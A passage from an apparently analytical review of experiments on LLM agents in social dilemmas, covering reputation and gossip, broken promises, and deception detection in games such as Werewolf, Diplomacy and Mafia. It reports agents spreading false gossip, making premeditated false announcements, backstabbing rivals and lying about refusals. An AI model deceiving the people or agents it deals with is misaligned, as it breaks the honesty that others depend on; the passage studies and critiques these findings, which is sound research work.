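Words might also let a recipient explain whether a refusal was justified, but ALIGN's tests provide little evidence about that. The strategy in Zhu and colleagues' proof that gossip can sustain cooperation has the same flaw as image scoring. Donors refuse anyone a past recipient has reported for defecting, and the refused player then truthfully reports the donor. In Ann's position, a donor would rather help Dan than get such a report. Ignoring reports from players who were themselves in bad standing can repair the strategy. Zhu and colleagues did add an agent that always defects, and the others helped it less and less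 as criticism of it built up. But this agent never posted messages, so the others could refuse it without risking a bad report.

Gossip, in the form of buyers' reviews, also helped in a market with six sellers and six buyers, where a good product cost the seller 1 point more to make than a poor one. With reviews, the share of good products rose from 11 to 99 per cent for DeepSeek's reasoning mode, but only from 0 to 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini. o4-mini was already at 82 per cent without reviews.

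Zhu and colleagues build the communication channel into the game. Recipients always see the donor's action correctly, every message reaches everyone, and names never change, but the messages don't have to be true. In the equilibrium they describe, a recipient's message doesn't affect its own payoff, so the recipient gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth. If sending a message reduced its payoff even slightly, a self-interested recipient would not send one.

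### Learning what a good name is worth

The LLM agents in ALIGN could work out the value of a reputation from the prompt. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) explain why this is harder for an agent that learns only from its rewards. When the agent helps someone, the recipient's report changes the agent's reputation, which changes how later partners treat it. Those partners' behaviour then changes their own reputations, and so on, so the reward for helping arrives late and through many different interactions. With each of four standard or reputation-based learning methods, agents ended up ignoring their partners' reputations in every test where the best policy depended on those reputations.

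Lin and colleagues' method calculates these effects, so the learner doesn't have to wait for them to show up in its rewards. They tested it on neural networks rather than LLMs. The learner fits a model of each of the other players from how they act and report. It then runs the game with these models and uses the chain rule to work out how a slightly larger gift would change its total reward. For example, take c = 1, b = 5 and gifts between 0 and 1, and suppose the learner's reputation is the average of two reports. If giving 0.1 more raises the recipient's report by 0.1, the learner's reputation rises by 0.05. Suppose the next partner then gives 0.05 more. The learner gives up 0.1 and gains 0.25, so the calculation favours giving more.

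In the hardest setting, the learner had to choose both its gifts and its reports about others. One of its two opponents never helped, and the other helped more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner reached 99 per cent of the full-cooperation payoff. When each pair met only once, so that reputation was the only link between encounters, it reached 79 per cent. Its gifts still depended on the recipient's reputation, but it now made the same report whatever the donor had done. This fits the point about ALIGN that a player who won't meet the donor again gains little or nothing from an accurate report.

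In this study the outside help comes from an established society, whose members already respond to reputations and never change their strategies. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to get by under an existing norm, but not that several learners would develop one together. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier trial-and-error learners cooperated from scratch only when researchers added either fixed-strategy players or an extra internal reward.

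### False gossip

Some of ALIGN's agents spread false reports without being told to. In one message, Gemini praised a defector for cooperating. In another, Qwen condemned a cooperator for defecting and urged everyone to stop helping it. These errors act like the misread actions described earlier, but the log is public, so all the agents see the same false report and can compare it with other reports.

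Zhu and colleagues also tested deliberate lies by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars. But no pair met twice, so each liar could receive false praise from its ally only once, while every other recipient could report the truth. Zhu and colleagues did not test a larger group of liars, which could outweigh the honest reports.

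Letting donors report on themselves did more damage, even though recipients still reported on them too. Qwen stopped helping and lied about 64 per cent of its refusals. In one explanation, it reasoned that nobody had a track record in the first round, so others might not know whom to believe. Llama helped 15 per cent of the time and its reports were true 15 per cent of the time, as would happen if it always claimed to have helped. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models. That is fair for five of the eight, but most of the benefit disappeared for Llama, Kimi and Qwen. It might help to record how truthful agents have been as well as how generous, as one sustainability game for LLM agents does.

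### Betraying trust once, or starting again under a new name

A player can also behave well until a single betrayal is worth more than its reputation. In the donation game with c = 1, b = 5 and γ = 0.8, a donor that keeps its good reputation can expect future payoffs worth (γb − γ²c)/(1 − γ²), or about 9.3 points. Losing these would outweigh the 1 point saved by refusing to donate, but not the 20 points gained from a larger betrayal. A long record can also make the betrayal look minor. After 20 good reports, one bad report lowers a simple average from 1 to about 0.95. An average that gives the latest report a weight of one fifth would fall to 0.8.

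None of the four studies tests this attack on LLM agents, because none includes a jump in stakes that would make it tempting. The closest evidence comes from games between fixed partners, where GPT-5 cooperated until the announced last round and then always defected. Lin and colleagues' learner, which was not an LLM, found it profitable to defect on partners in good standing when it played a prisoner's dilemma against two stern-judging opponents. It was not instructed to exploit anyone, only to maximise its own reward.

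Reputation also fails if players can replace a name that has a bad record. Suppose that donors help newcomers and that a player gives up k points to take a new name. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player who refuses to help and then changes its name earns b − k, while an honest player earns b − c. The cheat therefore earns more whenever k is below c. If names are free, the cheat earns 5 points and the honest player earns 4, however good everyone's records are.

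Donors can respond by helping newcomers less often. If they help a player without a record only 70 per cent of the time, the cheat's average falls to 3.5 points and honest players do better again. But honest newcomers who start as recipients also lose 1.5 points on average, before they have had a chance to help.

In all three LLM studies, agents keep the same names throughout, so there is no direct evidence on whether LLM agents would change names or guard against others who do. Worryingly, CoopEval's agents treated partners without a history better than partners who had just cooperated. Partners lacked a history only in the first round, so the difference may reflect how agents open a game. If it also holds for newcomers who arrive later, an agent would be treated better after changing its name than after building a good record.

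## Do LLM agents keep their promises?

A reputation records what an agent has done, while a promise concerns what it will do next, and the partner usually has to act before finding out whether the agent will keep it. In one set of experiments described below, recent LLM agents broke about half of the announcements they made to copies of themselves. Some of these breaches did no harm, and some left everyone better off.

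### When a costless message is worth believing

Whether cheap talk can carry information depends on what the sender gains if the receiver believes it. Suppose the sender announces "left" or "right", and then both players choose a side at the same time. The receiver earns 1 point if their choices match and nothing otherwise.

If the sender and receiver each earn a point only when they choose the same direction, they have the same interests. A sender that plans to go left wants the receiver to go left too, so it says "left". Once the receiver believes this, going left is also the sender's best choice. Both then earn 1 point, compared with an average of half a point each if they chose at random.

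Now suppose the sender earns its point when the two players choose different sides, like a penalty taker facing a goalkeeper. If the receiver believed the announcement, the sender would announce one side and choose the other. If the receiver assumed the announcement was false, the sender would tell the truth. In the only stable outcome, the receiver learns nothing from the message and each player earns half a point on average.

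A receiver may not know whether the sender wants to match or mismatch. If a share p of senders want to match, a receiver who follows every announcement earns p points on average, so following announcements beats ignoring them when p is above one half.

Shared interests make honest messages possible, but they don't guarantee that players will exchange useful information. If receivers ignore all messages, senders have no reason to make them informative, and if messages are uninformative, receivers are right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

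### What agents plan, announce and do

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what agents plan, say and do. In each round, each agent first writes a private plan stating the action it intends to take and what it will announce. The agents then announce an action one after another, so later speakers hear the earlier ones. Finally, each agent chooses its action in private. After the round, everyone sees all the announcements, actions and payoffs. Each agent rates the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and its ratings go into the prompt for its next plan.

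Comparing the three stages gives four patterns:

- The agent is fully honest if its plan, announcement and action all match.
- In premeditated deception, it announces something other than what it planned and then carries out the plan.
- In an impulsive deviation, it announces what it planned and then does something else.
- It may also plan to lie but end up doing what it announced.

The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the agent's plan when it made them.

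Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions of each setting. The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in groups whose agents all used the same model. The premeditation rate, in brackets, is calculated from the study's breakdown of the four patterns.

| Game | Rules for five players | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
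| Diner's dilemma | order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill equally | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| El Farol bar | going earns 10 if at most two go, otherwise −5; staying home earns 0 | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Fishing | catch 0 to 5 fish each; nobody gets any if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.2 (28) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | volunteers earn 0; the others earn 1, or −5 if nobody volunteers | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
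| Public goods | put 0 to 5 tokens in a pool that grows by half | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
| Weakest link | choose effort from 0 to 5; earn 3 × the lowest effort − 2 × one's own | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (–) | 25.0 (75) |

Across all 18 settings, agents broke 49 per cent of their announcements, and 79 per cent of those breaks were premeditated. Shi and colleagues report premeditation rates above 96 per cent for both GPT and Llama in the diner's dilemma and the bar game, but their breakdown shows a rate of 32 per cent for GPT in the bar game.

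Each model's honesty varied by game. Claude broke between 0 and 61.9 per cent of its announcements, GPT between 15.3 and 96.7 per cent, and Llama between 10.2 and 98.6 per cent. The results for the weakest-link game fit the theory of cheap talk well. A player who plans little effort in that game gains nothing when others work harder, so it has no reason to mislead them. Claude's agents always announced their true effort and earned the maximum of 5 points each, and GPT broke fewer announcements in this game than in any other.

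Some of the unplanned deviations are more reasonable than the label "impulsive" suggests. In the volunteer's dilemma, an agent that speaks early hears most of the other announcements only after making its own. If it has offered to volunteer and then hears three others offer as well, it can withdraw and earn 1 point without harming anyone, provided that one of the others keeps its promise. But if all the agents reason this way, no one volunteers. In the first round, Llama's agents broke 98 per cent of their announcements and every agent lost 5 points, so nearly all of them must have promised to volunteer and none did.

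Agents often became more honest with experience. In the public goods game, GPT broke 97 per cent of its announcements in the first round but only 5 per cent in the last, while Claude's rate fell from 100 to 8 per cent. But honesty did not always bring cooperation. GPT's agents ended with 5.03 points each, almost exactly what players get when nobody contributes, so they had mostly learned to announce that they would contribute little or nothing. Claude's payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50.

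The prompts probably encouraged some of the lying. They tell agents to maximise their own payoff, ask separately what they will do and what they will say, and call the final choice "private" and "actual". The first prompt doesn't mention any later rounds, so an agent had little reason at that point to protect its credibility.

### A broken announcement can leave everyone better off

In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 points to the diner and adds 8 to the bill, while the cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. Each diner earns 5 − 2 = 3 if all order the cheap dish and 10 − 8 = 2 if all order the expensive one. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more points from the dish and pays a fifth of the extra 6 on the bill, or 1.2. The switch therefore earns the diner 3.8 points and takes 1.2 from each of the others, whatever the others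 order.

GPT's and Llama's agents both broke nearly all their announcements in this game. GPT's agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, earning 2.00 points each, while Llama's agents did the reverse and earned 2.99. Each broken announcement by a Llama agent saved every other diner 1.2 points, so all five agents gained from this. Yet they gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07, close to the lowest possible. That rating is fair if trust means expecting others to do what they say, but it is a poor measure of how good they are as partners.

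In the bar game, Llama agents broke nearly all their announced plans and earned about 0 points. Almost all of them must have announced that they would go and then stayed home. They didn't harm each other, but two of them could have gone and earned 10 points each.

### When different models share a table

Shi and colleagues also put one or two agents running one model into a group of agents running another. The table shows average points per round in the diner's dilemma. A single outsider announces first, and two outsiders announce second and fourth.

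| Group | Each outsider | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One Claude with four GPTs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One Llama with four GPTs | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama with four Claudes | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT with four Llamas | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude with four Llamas | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Two Llamas with three GPTs | 4.38 | 1.53 |
| Two Llamas with three Claudes | 0.64 | 3.34 |

A lone Llama did badly from the first round onwards and did worse when it spoke last, scoring 0.23 points among GPTs and −0.10 among Claudes. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating an announcement as a commitment and ordering the cheap dish when others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order the expensive dish anyway.

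The payoff gaps are real, but the evidence that Llama lost by taking announcements at face value is mixed. In groups with one Llama announcing first, the GPT agents had a deception rate of 79 per cent and the Claude agents only 14 per cent. Yet Llama lost more to the Claudes, which mostly told the truth about ordering the expensive dish. In all-Llama groups, each agent heard the others announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The payoffs suggest that a lone Llama ordered the cheap dish in roughly a third of rounds among GPTs and half among Claudes. This lowered its payoff whether or not it trusted the others.

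The researchers' compliance measure, which records how often an agent's action matches another agent's announcement, doesn't settle the question either. Claude's agents matched Llama's announcements 80 per cent of the time, while Llama's agents matched Claude's 55 per cent of the time. This could be because Llama's agents often announced the expensive dish and Claude's agents would have ordered it anyway.

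The result for two Llamas with three GPTs is also hard to explain, because the Llamas earned far more than the GPTs. The same reversal appears in the fishing, volunteer's, public goods and weakest-link games, where a lone Llama earned less than its GPT partners but two Llamas earned more. Either the number of Llamas matters in a way that the mismatch account doesn't cover, or those figures contain an error.

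An agent can earn more than others without exploiting them. In the bar game, a Claude announcing first among four Llamas earned 7.40 points, while the Llamas earned 0.04 each. The Llamas were staying home, where they would have earned nothing with or without Claude. But in the diner's dilemma, Claude's gain came directly from the Llamas, which would have earned about 3 points each on their own.

### Promises that the models did not choose

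In the companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters write the announcements. The prompt tells each model what it and the other players have supposedly announced, and the model then chooses its action, so every model faces the same situations. Nine models played one-shot versions of the same six games in groups of three to five and broke 56.6 per cent of the announcements.

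Shi and colleagues sort broken promises by who would gain from the breach if everyone else kept their promises. The last column shows how often models committed each kind of breach when it was available.

| Kind of deviation | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | gains | no harm | 72.9% |
| Selfish | gains | loses | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not gain | gains | 27.7% |
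| Sabotaging | does not gain | does not gain | 19.3% |

Models were thus about twice as likely to break a promise when the gain was harmless as when it hurt the group. Withdrawing a redundant offer to volunteer is a win-win deviation, and ordering the expensive dish after promising to order the cheap one is a selfish deviation. Some sabotaging deviations may be failed attempts at free-riding, as when an agent withdraws the group's only offer to volunteer.

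The overall rate of 56.6 per cent is weaker evidence of deceit than it seems, because an agent that ignores its own announcements will often break them by chance. If each possible announcement comes up equally often, such an agent will break half of them in games with two actions and five sixths in games with six, which averages 66.7 per cent over three games of each type. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7 per cent at every group size, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were close to it, at 63.9 and 68.2 per cent. These models seem to have ignored their supposed announcements when choosing actions. Qwen3-30B was the main exception, breaking only 29.4 per cent.

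GPT-5.1 rated 20,428 of the models' explanations for awareness of the broken promise, and most models scored low. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is unreflective payoff-seeking rather than deliberate deception. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed that it was breaking its promise without mentioning it.

The researchers also argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. That doesn't follow, because an agent that writes its own announcement can choose one it means to keep, as Claude did in the weakest-link game.

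### Threats, diversions and broken peace

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied announcements between rivals. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents build industry and armies, and can attack their neighbours to seize their industry. Polluting industry and large armies use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The experimenters falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere. Each turn, an agent can announce whom it will attack next, or that it will attack nobody.

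The researchers compared these declarations with what the agents did on the next turn. They varied whether the prompt permitted lying and whether agents saw a record of how truthful each neighbour had been. The share of false declarations was 44 per cent without permission to lie and 65 per cent with it.

Agents made three kinds of false declaration. In a bluff, an agent threatens an attack and doesn't carry it out. In a diversion, it names one target and attacks another. In a backstab, it promises peace and then attacks. When agents were allowed to lie, diversions doubled from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations, but backstabbing stayed between about 0.4 and 2 per cent. Lying about targets makes sense because a neighbour with advance warning can prepare.

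The backstabbing rate is a share of all declarations, so it doesn't show how often agents kept their promises of peace. If they rarely promised peace, even a low rate could mean that they broke a large share of those promises. The agents also recorded no private plans, so some of the "lies" may be changes of mind after the situation changed.

The record of truthfulness left the overall rate of lying about the same but reduced backstabbing. It also lowered the share of games in which the biosphere ran out from 13 per cent to zero. The survival rate rose from 26 to 32 per cent for agents without permission to lie and from 40 to 47 per cent for those with it. This suggests that a reputation for honesty can be useful even if it doesn't make agents more honest overall, perhaps because neighbours can discount a known liar's words.

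Allowing declarations had mixed effects. The share of games with a complete collapse fell from 40 to 7 per cent, but the average survival rate of individual agents also fell, from 65 to 35 per cent, and attacks became slightly more common.

### Where talk raises cooperation

The clearest success for cheap talk is a four-player stag hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025). If all four players hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone hunts hares, the stag hunters earn nothing and each hare hunter earns 3. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all three partners will join is above 30 per cent. If the partners choose independently and are equally likely to join, each must be more than about 67 per cent likely to do so.

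In a stag hunt, four different models (Mixtral, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3) never chose stag without communication, but chose it 96.7 per cent of the time when each could first broadcast a single word. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, communication raised the rate of choosing stag from 52.2 to 100 per cent.

These payoffs are ideal for cheap talk because a hare hunter earns 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them towards the stag. In the two-player stag hunt described earlier, a hare hunter had a reason to lie because it did better when its partner went for the stag.

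Communication was less helpful in Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, where players could also pay to punish each other. When the pool was multiplied by 1.6, communication raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered average payoffs over ten rounds from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. If nobody had contributed or punished, each player would have ended with 200. Higher contributions should have raised payoffs, so the losses from punishment must have exceeded the gains.

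When the multiplier was 4, communication raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent. But at that multiplier players got back a full token for each one they contributed, so contributing no longer involved a sacrifice. The reported payoff of 480 tokens is puzzling, because full contribution for ten rounds would give each player 800 before any punishment.

Other experiments found that communication can help even when interests conflict, but that private messages alone help less than public ones. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of agents running on the same model cooperated on average 59 per cent of the time without communication, 70 per cent with only private messages, and 92 per cent with public messages or a mixture of public and private ones. Gemini's rate rose from 55.5 per cent without communication to 99.5 per cent with full communication, but fell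 to 31.5 per cent with private messages alone. The researchers suggest that private messages allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public ones create norms. Qwen reached only 62 per cent with full communication and sometimes lied while defecting.

The form of a message can also affect cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that pairs of selfish GPT-4o agents cooperated more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when they could exchange messages in natural language, but not when the messages were numerical. Better coordination can't explain the increase, because defection is still the dominant choice in that game. The words may have changed the agents' goals or led them to overlook the incentives.

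We have better reason to expect talk to work in repeated dilemmas. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.8, players who choose between grim trigger and constant defection face a stag hunt, because each does best by matching the other. So a player who says "I will cooperate as long as you do" has a reason to keep its word if the other believes it. But as in the two-player stag hunt, the message doesn't prove good intentions.

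In the conflict games in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), some agents publicly cited earlier peaceful play and the fact that the game would continue as reasons to expect restraint. Public communication reduced war overall, although 48.6 per cent of GPT-5's messages contained language about dominance or striking first.

### Does a written plan show intent?

Calling a lie premeditated suggests that the agent intended it. The evidence of intent in *When Agents Lie* is the private plan that the model writes before its announcement. In the diner's dilemma, the plans predicted the actions almost perfectly. GPT's action contradicted its plan in about 1 round in 1,000, even though its announcement was usually false.

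In other games, the plan was a poor guide to what the agent did. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT's action contradicted its plan 46 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. This may be because the best action in this game depends on what the others announce, and the plan also covers how the agent will react to those announcements. Recording only the intended action leaves out that part of the plan.

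The experimenters also show each agent its own plan again before it announces and before it acts. A model may therefore follow the plan just to stay consistent with its prompt, so a match between plan and action is not independent evidence of a hidden intention. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is generated text that may not reflect the process behind the model's choice, and they describe the premeditation as self-reported.

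Across this study and its companion, most broken promises look planned when the prompt asks for a plan and an announcement separately, and most look unreflective when it asks only for an action and a brief reason. The studies use partly different models and games, but what the prompt asks for must affect how much apparent intent the experimenters find.

Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game in an online league. A planning algorithm chose its moves, and a separate language model wrote messages to fit them. Meta aimed for it to be largely honest, but it could still make an agreement, then change its plan and break it. Researchers could check which moves Cicero was planning when it sent a message. It is less clear how much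 an LLM agent's written plan determines what it does.

Researchers could test whether a written plan guides an agent's behaviour by swapping it for a different one just before the agent acts. If the action changed to match the new plan, the plan would be guiding behaviour, whatever else was happening inside the model; otherwise, it would be closer to a commentary. Shi and colleagues also suggest comparing what agents do with measurements of the model's internal representations. A partner can judge whether an agent's word is reliable without either test, by comparing its past announcements with its past actions in a game with similar incentives.

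## Can LLM agents tell when another agent is deceiving them?

An agent dealing with a stranger has no past announcements to check, so it must rely on the message and what it knows about the sender's incentives. LLMs mostly do a little better than chance at detecting deception from this information. Whether that is useful depends on how common deception is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

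### Lies, liars and broken promises

Detecting deception can mean at least three tasks. The first is spotting a false statement by checking a message, such as a player's claim in Cleanup to have been cleaning the water, against the facts. The second is identifying a hostile player, whose goals conflict with the agent's own. The third is predicting whether a player will break a promise, which it may have made sincerely.

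Most of the research uses party games such as Werewolf, also known as Mafia. In Werewolf, a few players are werewolves, who know each other and kill one of the other players, the villagers, each night. By day, everyone talks and votes to remove a suspect. The werewolves win once they make up half the remaining players. A werewolf can say many true things, and a villager who accuses the wrong person says something false without lying. An agent could therefore be good at finding werewolves and bad at finding lies, or the reverse.

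Three numbers describe performance on any of these tasks. The hit rate is the share of deceptive cases the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are deceptive. A detector that flags every case has a perfect hit rate, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

### When a flag should change a decision

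In the trust game described earlier, investing earns the investor 10 points if the trustee shares and 0 if it doesn't. Holding back earns 6 if the trustee shares and 4 if it doesn't. If the trustee promises to share and keeps its word with probability h, investing earns 10h on average and holding back earns 6h + 4(1 − h), so investing is better when h is above 1/2.

The table shows what happens with 100 promises at two base rates if the investor has a detector with a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent.

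| | 10 promises false | 40 promises false |
|---|---|---|
| False promises flagged | 7 | 28 |
| Honest promises flagged | 18 | 12 |
| Chance that a flagged promise is honest | 72% | 30% |
| Chance that an unflagged promise is honest | 96% | 80% |
| Average points if the investor always invests | 9.00 | 6.00 |
| Average points if it holds back when it sees a flag | 8.56 | 6.64 |

When 10 per cent of promises are false, a flagged promise is still probably honest, so the investor should invest anyway. Refusing to invest after a flag loses 0.44 points a game. When 40 per cent are false, the investor should refuse, which gains 0.64 points.

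This detector is useful only when between about 22 and 73 per cent of promises are false. Above that range, even an unflagged promise is more likely to be false than honest, so the investor should always hold back.

### The same weak detector at two base rates

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents play 100 games of Werewolf. Each game had two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who could learn one player's role each night and a doctor who could protect one player. After each public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether the statement was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was. The paper doesn't name the model behind the agents.

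*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied Diplomacy games between people who had marked which of their own messages were lies. Only 842 of the 17,289 messages were marked as lies. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a message, the board position, and the moves that Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, predicted the sender would make, then asked whether the message was deceptive. They tested it on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies.

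The rates below come from the counts in the two studies. CTRL-D is Wongkamjan and colleagues' own method, which the next part describes.

| Detector | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged messages that were deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in WOLF | 72% | 57% | 44% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B in Diplomacy | 8% | 55% | 45% | 10% |
| CTRL-D in Diplomacy | 8% | 24% | 0.1% | 95% |

The WOLF agents and Llama were almost equally weak at detecting deception, but the WOLF agents' flags were right 77 per cent of the time and Llama's only 10 per cent. Nearly all of this difference comes from how common deception was in each test. In WOLF, 72 per cent of all statements were deceptive, so a flagged statement was only five percentage points more likely to be deceptive than the average statement. An observer who called every statement deceptive would have been right more often than the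 agents were. Agarwal and colleagues describe the agents as precise but prone to missing lies, but that precision mostly reflects the high base rate.

The labels in WOLF are also doubtful. Villagers labelled 71 per cent of their own statements deceptive and werewolves 76 per cent, though villagers have little to hide. Many villagers were probably labelling caution as deception. The abstract, however, puts the werewolves' figure at 31 per cent. The discussion says that outright fabrications were easier to catch than omissions, but in the data observers flagged 40 per cent of fabrications, 58 per cent of omissions and 51 per cent of truthful statements. Labelling each statement is a good idea, but these results are too inconsistent to support any particular detection rate.

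### Checking a promise against the sender's incentives

CTRL-D predicts broken promises mainly by asking whether an offer is too good to be true. It first extracts from a message what the sender wants the recipient to do and what the sender promises to do in return. It then uses Cicero's estimates of how good each position is for each player to calculate three quantities:

- The bait is what the recipient gains by going along with the proposal if the sender keeps its word.
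- The switch is what the recipient loses if it goes along and the sender does something else.
- The edge is what a sender who breaks its word gains from the recipient having gone along.

In the trust game, a trustee's promise to share has a bait of 10 − 6 = 4 points and a switch of 10 − 0 = 10. The edge is 20 − 4 = 16, because a trustee who keeps everything gets 20 points if the investor invests and 4 otherwise. A small neural network flags messages based on these three quantities and the message's wording.

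CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and wrongly flagged one honest message, so 95 per cent of its flags were correct. An agent should normally act on a flag that reliable, even though CTRL-D misses most lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 did not propose specific moves. These included false excuses and professions of loyalty.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran the method on games in which Cicero played. Reviewers compared each sender's commitments with its final orders and found that 73 per cent of the method's flags were correct. This tests promise-breaking more directly, since a player can break a promise it meant to keep.

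Incentives help detect deception in Diplomacy because the gain from betrayal changes with the position on the board. In a repeated trust game with fixed payoffs, every promise to share has the same bait, switch and edge values. These values show that the trustee has a reason to lie, but they can't be used to distinguish honest trustees from dishonest ones.

### Finding the hostile player

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared how well LLMs and people hide in Mafia. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 35 games played by GPT-4o agents and 28 played by people, with the roles of voted-out players removed, and guessed which two players were mafiosi. The table shows how often it got at least one right.

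| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games | Guessing among ten players, minus night victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% | 38% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% | 42% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% | 46% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the rules. The mafia never kill their own members at night, so a reader can rule out the victims as suspects without detecting any lies. This may explain part of the improvement over time.

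Over all days, GPT-4-Turbo succeeded 52 per cent of the time on GPT-4o games and 59 per cent on human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that LLMs deceive better than people. But the gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about 7 percentage points even if each day's guess counts as a separate test. The gap also reverses on the fourth day, which only 17 games reached. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and the human ones 6, so one kind of text may have been harder for GPT-4-Turbo to process.

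More recent models also beat chance, but not by much. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Five LLM judges saw single statements, half by ordinary werewolves and half by ordinary villagers, along with two labelled examples of each from the same model. The judges were right 60.8 to 70.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

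Those judges may have been picking up on players' roles rather than their lies. Werewolves know who their teammates are and villagers don't, which changes what they talk about even when both tell the truth. Cui and colleagues trained simple text classifiers to show how much a role alone affects language. One distinguished the werewolf side from villagers 88 per cent of the time. Another distinguished villagers from special roles on their own side, such as the seer, 90 per cent of the time, so neither result requires a classifier to recognise lies.

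Werewolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and also more expressing uncertainty. Their higher count of words from an emotion dictionary came almost entirely from one Chinese word meaning "too", as in "too much of a coincidence". An agent that learned these cues could misjudge honest players in a game with different roles.

Hostile players may also make few false claims for a fact-checker to catch. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports that in 1,100 text games of Among Us, where impostors secretly kill crew members, Llama 3.2 impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and rarely made outright false claims.

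### Do agents lie better than they detect?

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models' ability to deceive is growing faster than their ability to detect deception, citing three earlier studies. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), GPT-4 impostors lied convincingly, while detection was weak. In *AmongAgents* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024), GPT-4 could play a role in Among Us but was poor at detecting lies. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) found that GPT-4 was good at deceiving but easy to deceive. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), *Hoodwinked* also found that stronger models deceived better because they were more persuasive in discussion. Milkowski and Weninger cite similar results for newer reasoning models in Among Us.

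Deceiving and detecting are hard to compare because they have no common scale. Win rates don't provide one, since they depend heavily on the rules. Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games in WOLF, villagers won 10, and 20 had no declared winner. If the players had voted out someone at random every day and the doctor had never saved anyone, the werewolves would have won about 77 per cent of the time, so their success doesn't show that they lied well. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, impostors also won more often than the crew, but deceptive speech was not reliably linked to winning.

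*Mini-Mafia* avoids this problem by giving the two sides equal chances if votes are random. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduced the game to three surviving players: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who knows nothing. They talk for two rounds and then vote. Since the mafioso and detective normally vote against each other, the villager decides.

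Across 14,000 games between ten models, they modelled the mafioso's chance of winning, p, as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = v(m − d),

where m measures how well the mafioso deceives, d how well the detective reveals what it knows, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If v is 0, or if m equals d, each side wins half the time. Suppose v is 1 and the detective is ahead by 0.6. The mafioso then wins 35 per cent of games. A villager with v = 2 would cut that to 23 per cent.

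The mafiosi won 35 per cent of games overall, so an honest player with the facts usually beat a liar. This is evidence against any general claim that LLM liars can usually fool LLM listeners. However, the villager's task was fairly easy, because once the detective spoke up, the villager only had to decide which of two players to believe.

The models varied widely as villagers. Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6 per cent, no better than chance. In one game, Claude said it was leaning towards believing the detective and then voted against her. Detection also depended on whether the detective shared information. As detective, GPT-5 Mini nearly always did so in the first round, while in 70 per cent of games Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role.

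These scores can rank models within a role, but they can't show that a model lies better than it detects lies, because m and v measure different things. *Hidden in Plain Text* can't show this either, because its detector is an older model than the players. A fair test would use the same models as senders and receivers, with messages whose truth the experimenters can check.

### When lying is a choice

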